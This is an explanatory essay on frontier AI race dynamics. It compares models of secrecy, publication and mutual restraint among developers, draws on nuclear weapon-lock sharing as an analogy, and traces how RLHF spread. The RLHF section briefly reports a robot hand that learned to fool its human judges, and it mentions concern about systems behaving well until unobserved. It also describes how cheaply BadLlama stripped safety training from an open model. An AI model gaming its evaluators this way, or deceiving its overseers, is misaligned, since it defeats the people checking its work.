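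The fourth premise is that companies will adopt safety standards unevenly unless advocates and policymakers push for them. Companies' safety policies, which are published rules on the safeguards they need before deploying more dangerous models, provide some evidence for this. *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom*, another LessWrong post, judges that many of the policies that followed Anthropic's were substantially less strict, and that several companies' policies never mention ending a deployment. These are one author's judgments, and a company's written policy may not match what it does.

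The same post says that Anthropic later made its own policy substantially less strict. That supports the claim that burdensome safeguards are hard for one company to sustain alone, but it also undermines the argument that they make a careful company fall behind, because the company can relax them instead. It then keeps its place in the race but gives up some of the safety that made its place valuable.

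## Models in which publication slows the race

A careful developer may relax its safeguards because it fears losing its place in the race. A private research result can ease that fear by adding to the developer's lead. Publication might also ease it, because no developer can pull ahead with results that everyone has. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this idea, and in its model complete publication slows developers to the pace they would choose together.

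### The value of a month

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It has N identical labs. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

The danger at any moment depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving, and how much the labs have learned about safety. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds. Slower development lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach each level, but it also keeps them at that level for longer.

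Gan measures the balance with V, the value of a month. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe and H is its total over the takeoff period, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose a lab raises its research share x slightly. For each unit of extra research, this adds H′(x) to the total hazard and saves τ(x) months. Then

V = H′(x)/τ(x)

V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. In the main scenario, where half of all compute goes to research, a month of delay lowers H by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. V is therefore 0.083, or 8.3% a month, which differs slightly from the difference between those two figures because of rounding.

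The case for slowing down depends on that extra knowledge. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

### Why separate labs hurry

In this model, only one lab wins the prize for commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

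Consider a lab that could arrive a month earlier by doing more research. Its own systems account for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the extra danger costs it V/N. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its money sooner. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

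V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every lab and aims to maximise their total payoff. The rule has to count the whole hazard. It can't improve anyone's odds, since all the labs arrive together, so the only gain from speed is r. The coordinated condition is

V = r

Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize worth half of what is at stake. Racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3%. This threshold consists of 0.25 percentage points from discounting, 0.50 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the labs followed a common rule, the threshold would be 0.25%, or 1/33 as high.

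| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

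The common rule amounts to a near pause on capability research. Takeoff still finishes within six years because, in the model, the labs' compute doubles every six months, however slowly they use it. If the delay is limited to 12 months, which seems closer to what governments or investors might tolerate, the benefit is much smaller.

None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set κ to produce that result. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore what remained after discounting and the shared hazard accounted for 0.75.

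The results also depend on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed.

A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. If it cuts its research to the coordinated level, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that commits six companies to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

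The model also includes risk compensation, meaning that labs race faster when safety research improves. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by using 61% of their compute for research, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. In this model, a published safety method would still do more good than harm, even though every lab would use some of the benefit to go faster.

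### What happens when every finding is public

Suppose every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same findings and finish on the same date. Extra research can't improve a lab's odds of winning the prize, so there is no longer a race.

Publication also removes the incentive to speed up that the shared hazard creates. A lab that keeps its findings private can arrive a month earlier without changing its rivals' systems, but a lab that publishes must bring the whole industry forward by a month to do the same, and face all the added danger.

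Gan's Proposition 3 makes this precise. Let z be the average research share across the labs and T(z) the date on which they all arrive. If Π is the value of the prize and B is the value of each lab's other business, every lab's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H(z)) · e^(−rT(z)) · (B + Π/N)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, the second is discounting, and the third no longer depends on what any lab does. A little more research by one lab raises the average by 1/N of that amount, so the logarithm of its payoff changes at the rate

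(1/N) · [−H′(z) + rτ(z)]

The lab has no reason to change its research when the bracket is zero. That happens when H′(z)/τ(z) = r, which is the coordinated condition V = r. The condition fixes only the average, so one lab could do most of the research and another almost none.

At the racing pace, a lab that arrived a month earlier used to lose 2.75% to hazard and gain the same amount, 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds. Once everything is public, it loses 8.3% and gains 0.25%. All three labs therefore cut their research until it reaches 0.06% of compute.

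Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this. First, publication comes after a lag, which gives the originator a period of exclusivity and restores part of the contest. With Gan's value of κ, a six-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. How long such head starts last is an empirical question.

Labs also keep some research private, and that research gives them a reason to speed up again. Each lab would prefer its rivals to publish while it holds something back, so publication needs enforcement, as a speed limit does. Third, the model leaves out foreign rivals, who also receive published findings. Labs that shared only domestically would need a way to keep the findings in the country.

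Proposition 3 is also about publishing everything, whereas researchers usually decide about one paper at a time. Suppose one paper describes a method that doubles what a lab gets from each unit of research compute. Gan doesn't discuss this case, but the equations imply that the method would not change the pace, whether one lab had it or all three. Only the danger keeps these labs from spending more of their compute on research. A lab with the method would halve the share it spends on research and arrive on the same date.

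That is hard to believe of real labs, which serve customers because customers pay them. The model leaves this revenue out. A lab short of compute would use the method to go faster. If publication brought every lab forward by a month and none adjusted, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 77%.

### The missing careful leader

All of Gan's labs spend the same share on safety and create the same danger at a given speed, so the selection effect is zero by assumption. The model can't show that a careful leader should publish, because no lab in it is more careful than the others and so has a lead worth protecting.

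Adding one careless lab changes the result a great deal. Suppose two of the three labs fear catastrophe as before and the third ignores it. Once everything is public, the two worried labs stop their capability research, since the frontier is already moving faster than they would like. The third puts 95% of its compute into research, the most the model allows. By Gan's averaging rule, takeoff then lasts about 21 months, compared with 18 in the original race and 69 under a common rule. (The rule counts one lab's findings at only a third of their usual strength. At full strength, takeoff would last 14.6 months.)

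The least worried lab therefore sets the pace for everyone, and the careful labs no longer have a lead they could use for safety work. A lab can have this effect without being reckless. On Gan's figures, a lab that puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 4% has no reason to go slower than 50% research, even when everything is public.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from Gan's by modeling adopters with opposite aims. An AI company decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new system. The defender's welfare depends on the gap between their capabilities, and hardly at all on the level they share. Giving both sides the system at once therefore does little for the defender, while giving the defender early access protects it by putting it ahead. This is the argument for restricted sharing, and it depends on the company knowing who is the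 defender and who is the attacker.

Publication could also make a race more dangerous by making it closer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both the short and the long term. But he warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance.

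Both arguments start from the fact that publication narrows gaps. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched teams take no precautions because the slightest advantage wins. Gan's labs are also evenly matched, but they can't gain an advantage by working faster because their rivals get every finding immediately. Whether publication calms or intensifies a race therefore depends on whether a developer can still pull ahead afterwards. In practice, a developer usually can, with better chips, better engineers or unpublished research.

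### Mutual restraint with private methods

Rivals may be able to slow down without sharing their methods if each can see the other's progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

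A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh ask when both firms would follow what they call a pacing strategy:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If safety is too far behind, it keeps racing.
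- Once the firms are level, they advance together along the safety threshold. If they are somewhat above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race, because waiting would take too long.

Unlike in the Armstrong race, the leader in this model gives up its lead. It is willing to do so because it expects its rival to stop racing once the two are level.

Whether that expectation can hold depends on the hazard above the threshold. Racing instead of pacing gives a firm 1 − g more capability per unit of time. When both firms race, each gains profits at rate α − β for that extra capability, so if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) they would both rather race. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth, worth (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress continues. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never stops, at least for a while. Between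 these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, which means that neither firm gains by departing from them alone. (When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant hazard that makes racing equally valuable.)

A small difference in earnings can be enough to keep the firms in the worse equilibrium. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too.

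Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold still grow quickly. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.75 halves both. Publishing the safety part of a result could therefore encourage restraint, whereas in Gan's model it encourages firms to go somewhat faster. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other as the race unfolds, while Gan's choose one research share and keep it.

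### Hidden progress makes restraint harder

Firms often have more capable systems than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a system and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed systems. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then race unseen for a period L. By the time its rival reacts, the firm has built a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't erase by racing in response.

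The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With these values, that gain multiplies the firm's profits by about seven if its rival's capability stays the same.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria when progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
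|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Racing and pacing | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Any |

Visibility matters most when the danger is moderate. If the hazard is 0.6, even a short period of hidden progress makes cheating worthwhile. A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium with any lag at all.

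Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal systems. Their example is METR, which measures what AI models can do. Such an evaluator could tell rivals how capable a system is without revealing how to build it. Some developers have since accepted the idea of embedded evaluators as part of a wider call to pace frontier AI development.

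Faster information isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies an earlier version of the problem in which a firm that stops can never restart, and news of its stopping reaches the rival after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But if each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and would ever stop, faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the rival to stop first. An equilibrium in which both stop early can then disappear as news speeds up, and return only when news becomes fast enough.

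### When disclosing capability levels reduces risk

Fudenberg and Koh value disclosure because it lets firms respond to cheating. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models a race in which each side makes a single choice about safety, so there is no cheating to detect. It adds luck to the Armstrong race. A state that performs better is more likely to win, and the decisiveness of the race determines how much a small lead improves its chances.

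Disclosure calms rivals if it shows that they are far apart, but if it shows that they are close, both may cut safety sharply to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the article's main example, where each state considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster, public knowledge of capabilities becomes the more dangerous condition when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, if two states were equally capable and one took every precaution while the other took none, the careless one would win 99.8% of the time.

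A less decisive race is safer when the two sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that disclosure seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. The conclusion about disclosure could reverse later, since a race tends to become more decisive as people learn what works.

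The article illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. But when the launch of Sputnik accurately showed that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, the United States sped up its own.

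These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and both races had other causes. The missile case still suggests that disclosure has to be credible. A developer's claims about its own systems may frighten rivals without informing them, which is another argument for outside evaluators.

The model also allows the loser of the race to cause part of the danger. Overall risk then rises, because each side benefits less from its own caution. The least capable states often become more careful, since their mistakes now matter even if they lose, while moderately capable states become the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore recommend directing safety incentives towards capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This seems to conflict with the earlier arithmetic, in which a safety method did the most good among careless rivals.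 But both can be right if the dangerous rivals are close behind the leader and those further back have little chance of building anything.

Disclosing a capability level, such as a test score, therefore changes what rivals believe about the race, while publishing a method, such as a training recipe, also changes how fast they can progress. A developer could let evaluators publish its test scores while keeping its training recipe private. The separation isn't perfect, because rivals can learn where to look from a demonstration that something is possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof of concept can increase competition.

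### What decides between secrecy and publication

Whether to keep a result with a careful leader or publish it to everyone depends first on how much the developers differ in safety. If they are equally careful, keeping the result with the leader does not make a safer developer more likely to win, so secrecy can help only by making the leader more careful. If one developer is much safer than the rest, publication must reduce risk enough to make up for the lead that developer loses.

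Publication may not have to slow the race much to make up for the loss of a careful leader's advantage. In the invented example from the opening section, the leader's exclusive use of a result lowered total risk only from 0.250 to 0.242. Publication would lower it further if it slowed the race enough to cut every developer's chance of catastrophe by just over 3%. In the original calculation, publication raised every developer's chance by 10%. Whether publication raises or lowers these chances matters more than the exact size of the leader's advantage.

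Whether publication slows the race depends on how complete it is. If a developer can still build a private lead, sharing a result mostly makes the race closer and, as in the Armstrong race, more dangerous. If nobody can build a private lead, Gan's result applies and developers have no reason to race. Partial publication could therefore be worse than publishing everything or nothing. A single developer can bring about only partial publication, so Gan's result supports an enforced industry-wide rule much more strongly than it supports a decision to release one paper.

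The case for publication depends on developers fearing a catastrophe enough to slow down once speed no longer helps them win the prize. It also depends on every serious competitor publishing, because a careless developer could otherwise read everyone else's findings, publish none of its own, and take the lead. The case for secrecy depends instead on the leader using its lead to improve safety, as in the Armstrong model.

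## Giving safety technology to a rival: nuclear weapons

A leader can also give only the safety part of a result directly to a rival, instead of publishing it all or keeping it all secret. The United States did this with nuclear weapons, though the amount it shared ranged from a lot to almost nothing.

### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, including the soldiers who guard it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons stationed in allied countries in Europe. Early versions were simple coded switches, while later ones sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after several wrong codes.

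A nuclear power has good reason to want its rivals' weapons to have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, because such a launch could start a war neither government wants. But helping a rival install these locks is dual-use. A lock that is hard to bypass has to connect to the circuits that set off the warhead, so an engineer who explains the lock in detail may also reveal something about the warhead's design.

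The locks can also lead the rival to handle its weapons less cautiously, which is risk compensation by a government instead of a company. A government that doesn't trust its own officers may keep its warheads in a few guarded stores, away from the missiles. With good locks, it can send the warheads out to bases and submarines. This makes them harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but also quicker to use and exposed to accidents in more places.

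The leader may refuse to share even when sharing would make everyone safer. In the invented example from the opening section, if the leader gives its rivals a method that cuts their chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.3, total risk falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Sharing the method may also make the rivals more capable, but their chance of winning would have to rise from 50% to 75% before total risk returned to 0.25.

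The leader would lose interest much sooner. If it considers a rival's success half as bad as a catastrophe (an enmity of 0.5), it breaks even when the rivals' chance of winning reaches about 55%. If it considers the two equally bad, making the rival safer is worth nothing to it, even with no leak.

That calculation assumes a single decisive winner. Nuclear rivals are closer to the case where anyone's failure can harm everyone. In that case, giving a rival the same safety technology lowers total risk from 0.46 to 0.37, regardless of who is ahead.

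### When the United States shared and when it refused

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to study the American record. He argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. A leader can explain a simple device in general terms, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. To pass it on, the two sides' engineers have to work closely together, which requires trust and risks revealing other secrets.

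In the first of four cases that Ding compares, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, a type of lock for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in 1961–1963, during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding's work, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to tell how much the American explanation contributed.

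China had less success in the 1990s, by which time the locks had become much more complex. American and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in 1994 on subjects such as securing nuclear material, but the United States withheld the locks. The exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

Russia received far more help over roughly the same period. From 1994, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques rather than specific weapon designs. The cooperation lasted more than a decade.

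Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, received American training and equipment for guarding its arsenal, but not the locks. Each side was suspicious of the other, and Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Pakistan developed its own controls.

The contrast between the Soviet Union and China supports Ding's theory. The United States gave the Soviet Union a simple lock but later refused China a complex one, even though China posed a much smaller nuclear threat than the Soviet Union had. The contrast between China and Russia suggests that working relationships between scientists also matter.

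Complexity probably made sharing harder, but four cases with the same donor can't show how much of the difference it explains, because the cases also differed in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly, and had a huge arsenal that the United States feared Russia could no longer guard. Sharing with Pakistan also raised legal doubts, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping states outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons.

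### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

The United States asked for nothing in return when it explained the locks on its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* instead models a trade in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of work. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons.

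No court could enforce such a deal between rival states, so it lasts only if each side prefers to keep it. The laggard keeps it because it receives useful technology without having to do the research, and the leader does so because the laggard can always start racing again.

That threat lasts only if the laggard stays close enough to catch up. Suppose the leader makes one discovery a year and shares an older one each year. The laggard is then no further behind in year ten than in year one, and could return to the race with the same chance of winning. If the leader stopped sharing, it would face the competitor it had been trying to keep out.

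Paying the laggard in cash doesn't preserve its threat to race. Suppose the laggard starts three discoveries behind, and the leader pays it each year to do no research. The gap grows by one discovery a year. Once it reaches six, the laggard has no hope of catching up, so the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing the year before, while it still had a chance. Knowing that, the leader wouldn't pay in that year either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal never starts. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

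Cash could still work if progress were so slow or irregular that the last payment was far off. Stafford and Trager claim only that sharing technology can succeed in some cases where the leader can't credibly promise to keep paying.

They also find that when the rewards of winning are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 units to either side. The deal gives the laggard 35 units more than it would get from the everyday benefits of its own research. It costs the leader 20, because a competitor can now use discoveries that the leader would otherwise have had to itself. (The laggard can gain more than the leader loses because it saves the cost of repeating the research and making the same mistakes.)

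| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Does the laggard want the deal? | Does the leader want the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | No, racing is worth 45 | Yes, it avoids an expected loss of 45 |
| Medium | 30% | Yes, racing is worth 30 | Yes, it avoids an expected loss of 30 |
| Large | 15% | Yes, racing is worth 15 | No, it would pay 20 to avoid a loss of 15 |

When the gap is large, the laggard will probably lose, but it may still do the dangerous research for its everyday benefits. If those benefits were small, it might drop out without any deal.

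Higher stakes change how far behind the laggard must be for both sides to accept the deal. If winning were worth 200 units and the terms stayed the same, the laggard's chance of winning would have to be between 10% and 17.5%, a lower and narrower range than before.

This complicates the advice to keep a careful leader as far ahead as possible. A very large lead can remove the leader's reason to bargain while the laggard keeps working. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives another reason for concern, which is that a hostile and still fairly capable laggard may gamble on unsafe systems.

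Stafford and Trager also find that the deal doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. That makes sense if cheating is unlikely to benefit the cheater. A laggard that secretly resumes research risks losing a steady supply of free technology for a small chance of winning, and a large project would be hard to hide.

The harder requirement is that the technology the leader shares must not help much with the work the laggard has given up. The nuclear record is mixed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and far fewer countries have built the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful use. A general method for training AI systems could be even harder to confine to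 peaceful uses.

### AI safety work that rivals could share

To compare areas of AI safety work that rival states could do together, Bucknall and colleagues rated each one for four kinds of risk.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
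| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and rules for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Their content is mostly common knowledge. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

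Verification means checking a claim, such as which dataset a developer used to train a model. The rivals can agree in advance what the check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by limiting the resolution of the cameras. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security, though, and a state that helped design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

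Evaluations are riskier because a good test of what a model can do often includes ways to improve its performance. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it. Tests for false or biased answers are easier to share.

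Shared infrastructure can range from testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster. A cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous systems, but sharing it would make a partner's progress easier to see. Sharing testing software is less likely to expose national secrets.

These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and none is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues also don't estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. That omission matters here because protocols and verification don't change the model, which partly explains why they carry little capability risk but also means they don't directly make it safer. A shared definition of an incident, for example, makes no system safer until a developer acts on it. Methods that make the model behave better could reduce a rival's chance of catastrophe more directly, but they are also more likely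 to make its model more useful.

Some of the work on their list resembles a permissive action link more closely. Rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights from theft while keeping the details of their own defences secret. They could also share ways to test the systems that monitor a deployed model for cyberattacks or attempts to subvert its overseers. Bucknall and colleagues think this would be less risky than jointly testing the models.

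A rival would learn little from either kind of safeguard about how to train a stronger model. But as with warhead locks, risk compensation could reduce the benefit if good monitoring led a developer to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Copying a published method

The nuclear comparison is weakest on who controls the transfer. When a safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, the leader can withhold it by refusing to send its engineers. A rival can often use a published AI method without such help. Anyone with access to a language model can type "think step by step". For more complicated methods, a capable laboratory may be able to reproduce the result from a paper and some code.

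AI research also routinely crosses borders. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. The design greatly advanced AI in general, so an American company's investment in China helped developers far beyond Microsoft and China.

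A safety method that is easy to copy is easier to give away, but the leader can no longer choose who receives it. Sharing it within a trusted network of researchers could preserve some control, as long as nobody in the network passes it on.

Publishing discoveries also weakens Stafford and Trager's bargain. A laggard has no reason to give up dangerous research in exchange for discoveries it can read in a journal, and the leader can't punish cheating by withholding them. The leader would need to offer something it could stop supplying, such as unpublished methods or access to computing power.

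AI does have its own tacit knowledge. Running a very large training project takes experience that no paper fully conveys. Ding's theory may therefore apply better to engineering the largest systems than to a single training trick.

Unlike many AI safety methods, the locks also didn't make the weapons more powerful. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals in 1961, so a better lock did little to change which side was ahead. AI developers are still competing to build their systems, and a method that makes a model more reliable can help a developer sell it and fund the next one.

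Finally, the recipient has to want the safeguard. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of a warhead, whereas a careless AI developer may see no comparable danger.

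## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that every developer adopted

Even careless AI developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method they got from safety researchers, because it also made their models easier to sell. RLHF trains a model to behave in ways people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and by the end of 2023 most major chatbots used it or a similar method.

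### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a lot about the world but doesn't make it helpful. If a user types a question, the model may continue with three more questions, as a web page might.

Developers usually begin to correct this by training the model on good answers that people have written. Then they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score, r. It treats the scores as predicting the choices:

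P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if A scores two points higher.

Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for people here because training needs far more judgements than they could supply. For each answer, the training tries to increase

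r − β log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model may find strange answers that the reward model scores highly and people would dislike.

Safety researchers wanted a way to train AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare short clips of its movements. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Because the method rewards whatever looks good to the people judging, it can also reward a system for deceiving them. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the hand only appeared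 to be holding the object.

Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, expected this kind of problem. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains why he worked on the method anyway. He thought simple versions might eventually fail, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complex actions and because a system might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. But most researchers he spoke to considered human feedback too expensive to use, so they took little interest in its deeper flaws. He hoped a working version would lead to better ones, such as debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

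The same training makes a model more useful, since people prefer answers that do what they asked. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that alignment researchers are really solving the old problem of building a product people will pay for. Which problem RLHF solves depends largely on how the developer instructs its raters. The model becomes more helpful if raters reward helpful answers, and it learns to refuse to explain how to make a weapon if they also reward those refusals. A developer can therefore use RLHF to improve capability and leave out much of the safety training without changing the method.

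### Which part each developer took

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly to make InstructGPT, released in January 2022, more helpful. During training, it told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also better at following instructions, including harmful ones, so it produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for respectful language but more when asked for toxic text.

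OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free chatbot that both answered questions and refused many harmful requests. The refusals also had commercial value. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because users got it to post racist messages. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Two other developers had already trained chatbots with both parts. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published its work on helpful and harmless assistants in April 2022. DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow that September but didn't release it to the public. It trained Sparrow on one set of human ratings for good answers and another for broken rules.

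That December, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces most human judgements about harm with judgements by an AI model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the revised answers. Next, a model uses the principles to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and these choices are used to train the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The method made safety training cheaper to adopt, because developers no longer had to pay people to compare thousands of harmful answers.

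Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon followed. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Hugging Face's Zephyr, released that October, was trained only for helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation, a newer technique that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its developers reported that removing the built-in safety behaviour from the training data improved its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that closely tracks general capability. They also warned that the model would probably produce harmful text on request.

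When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can remove its safety training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 while keeping its general capabilities. So even a developer that adopts both the safety and capability parts of the method can end up passing on mainly the capability part.

### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

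Christiano published his defence less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

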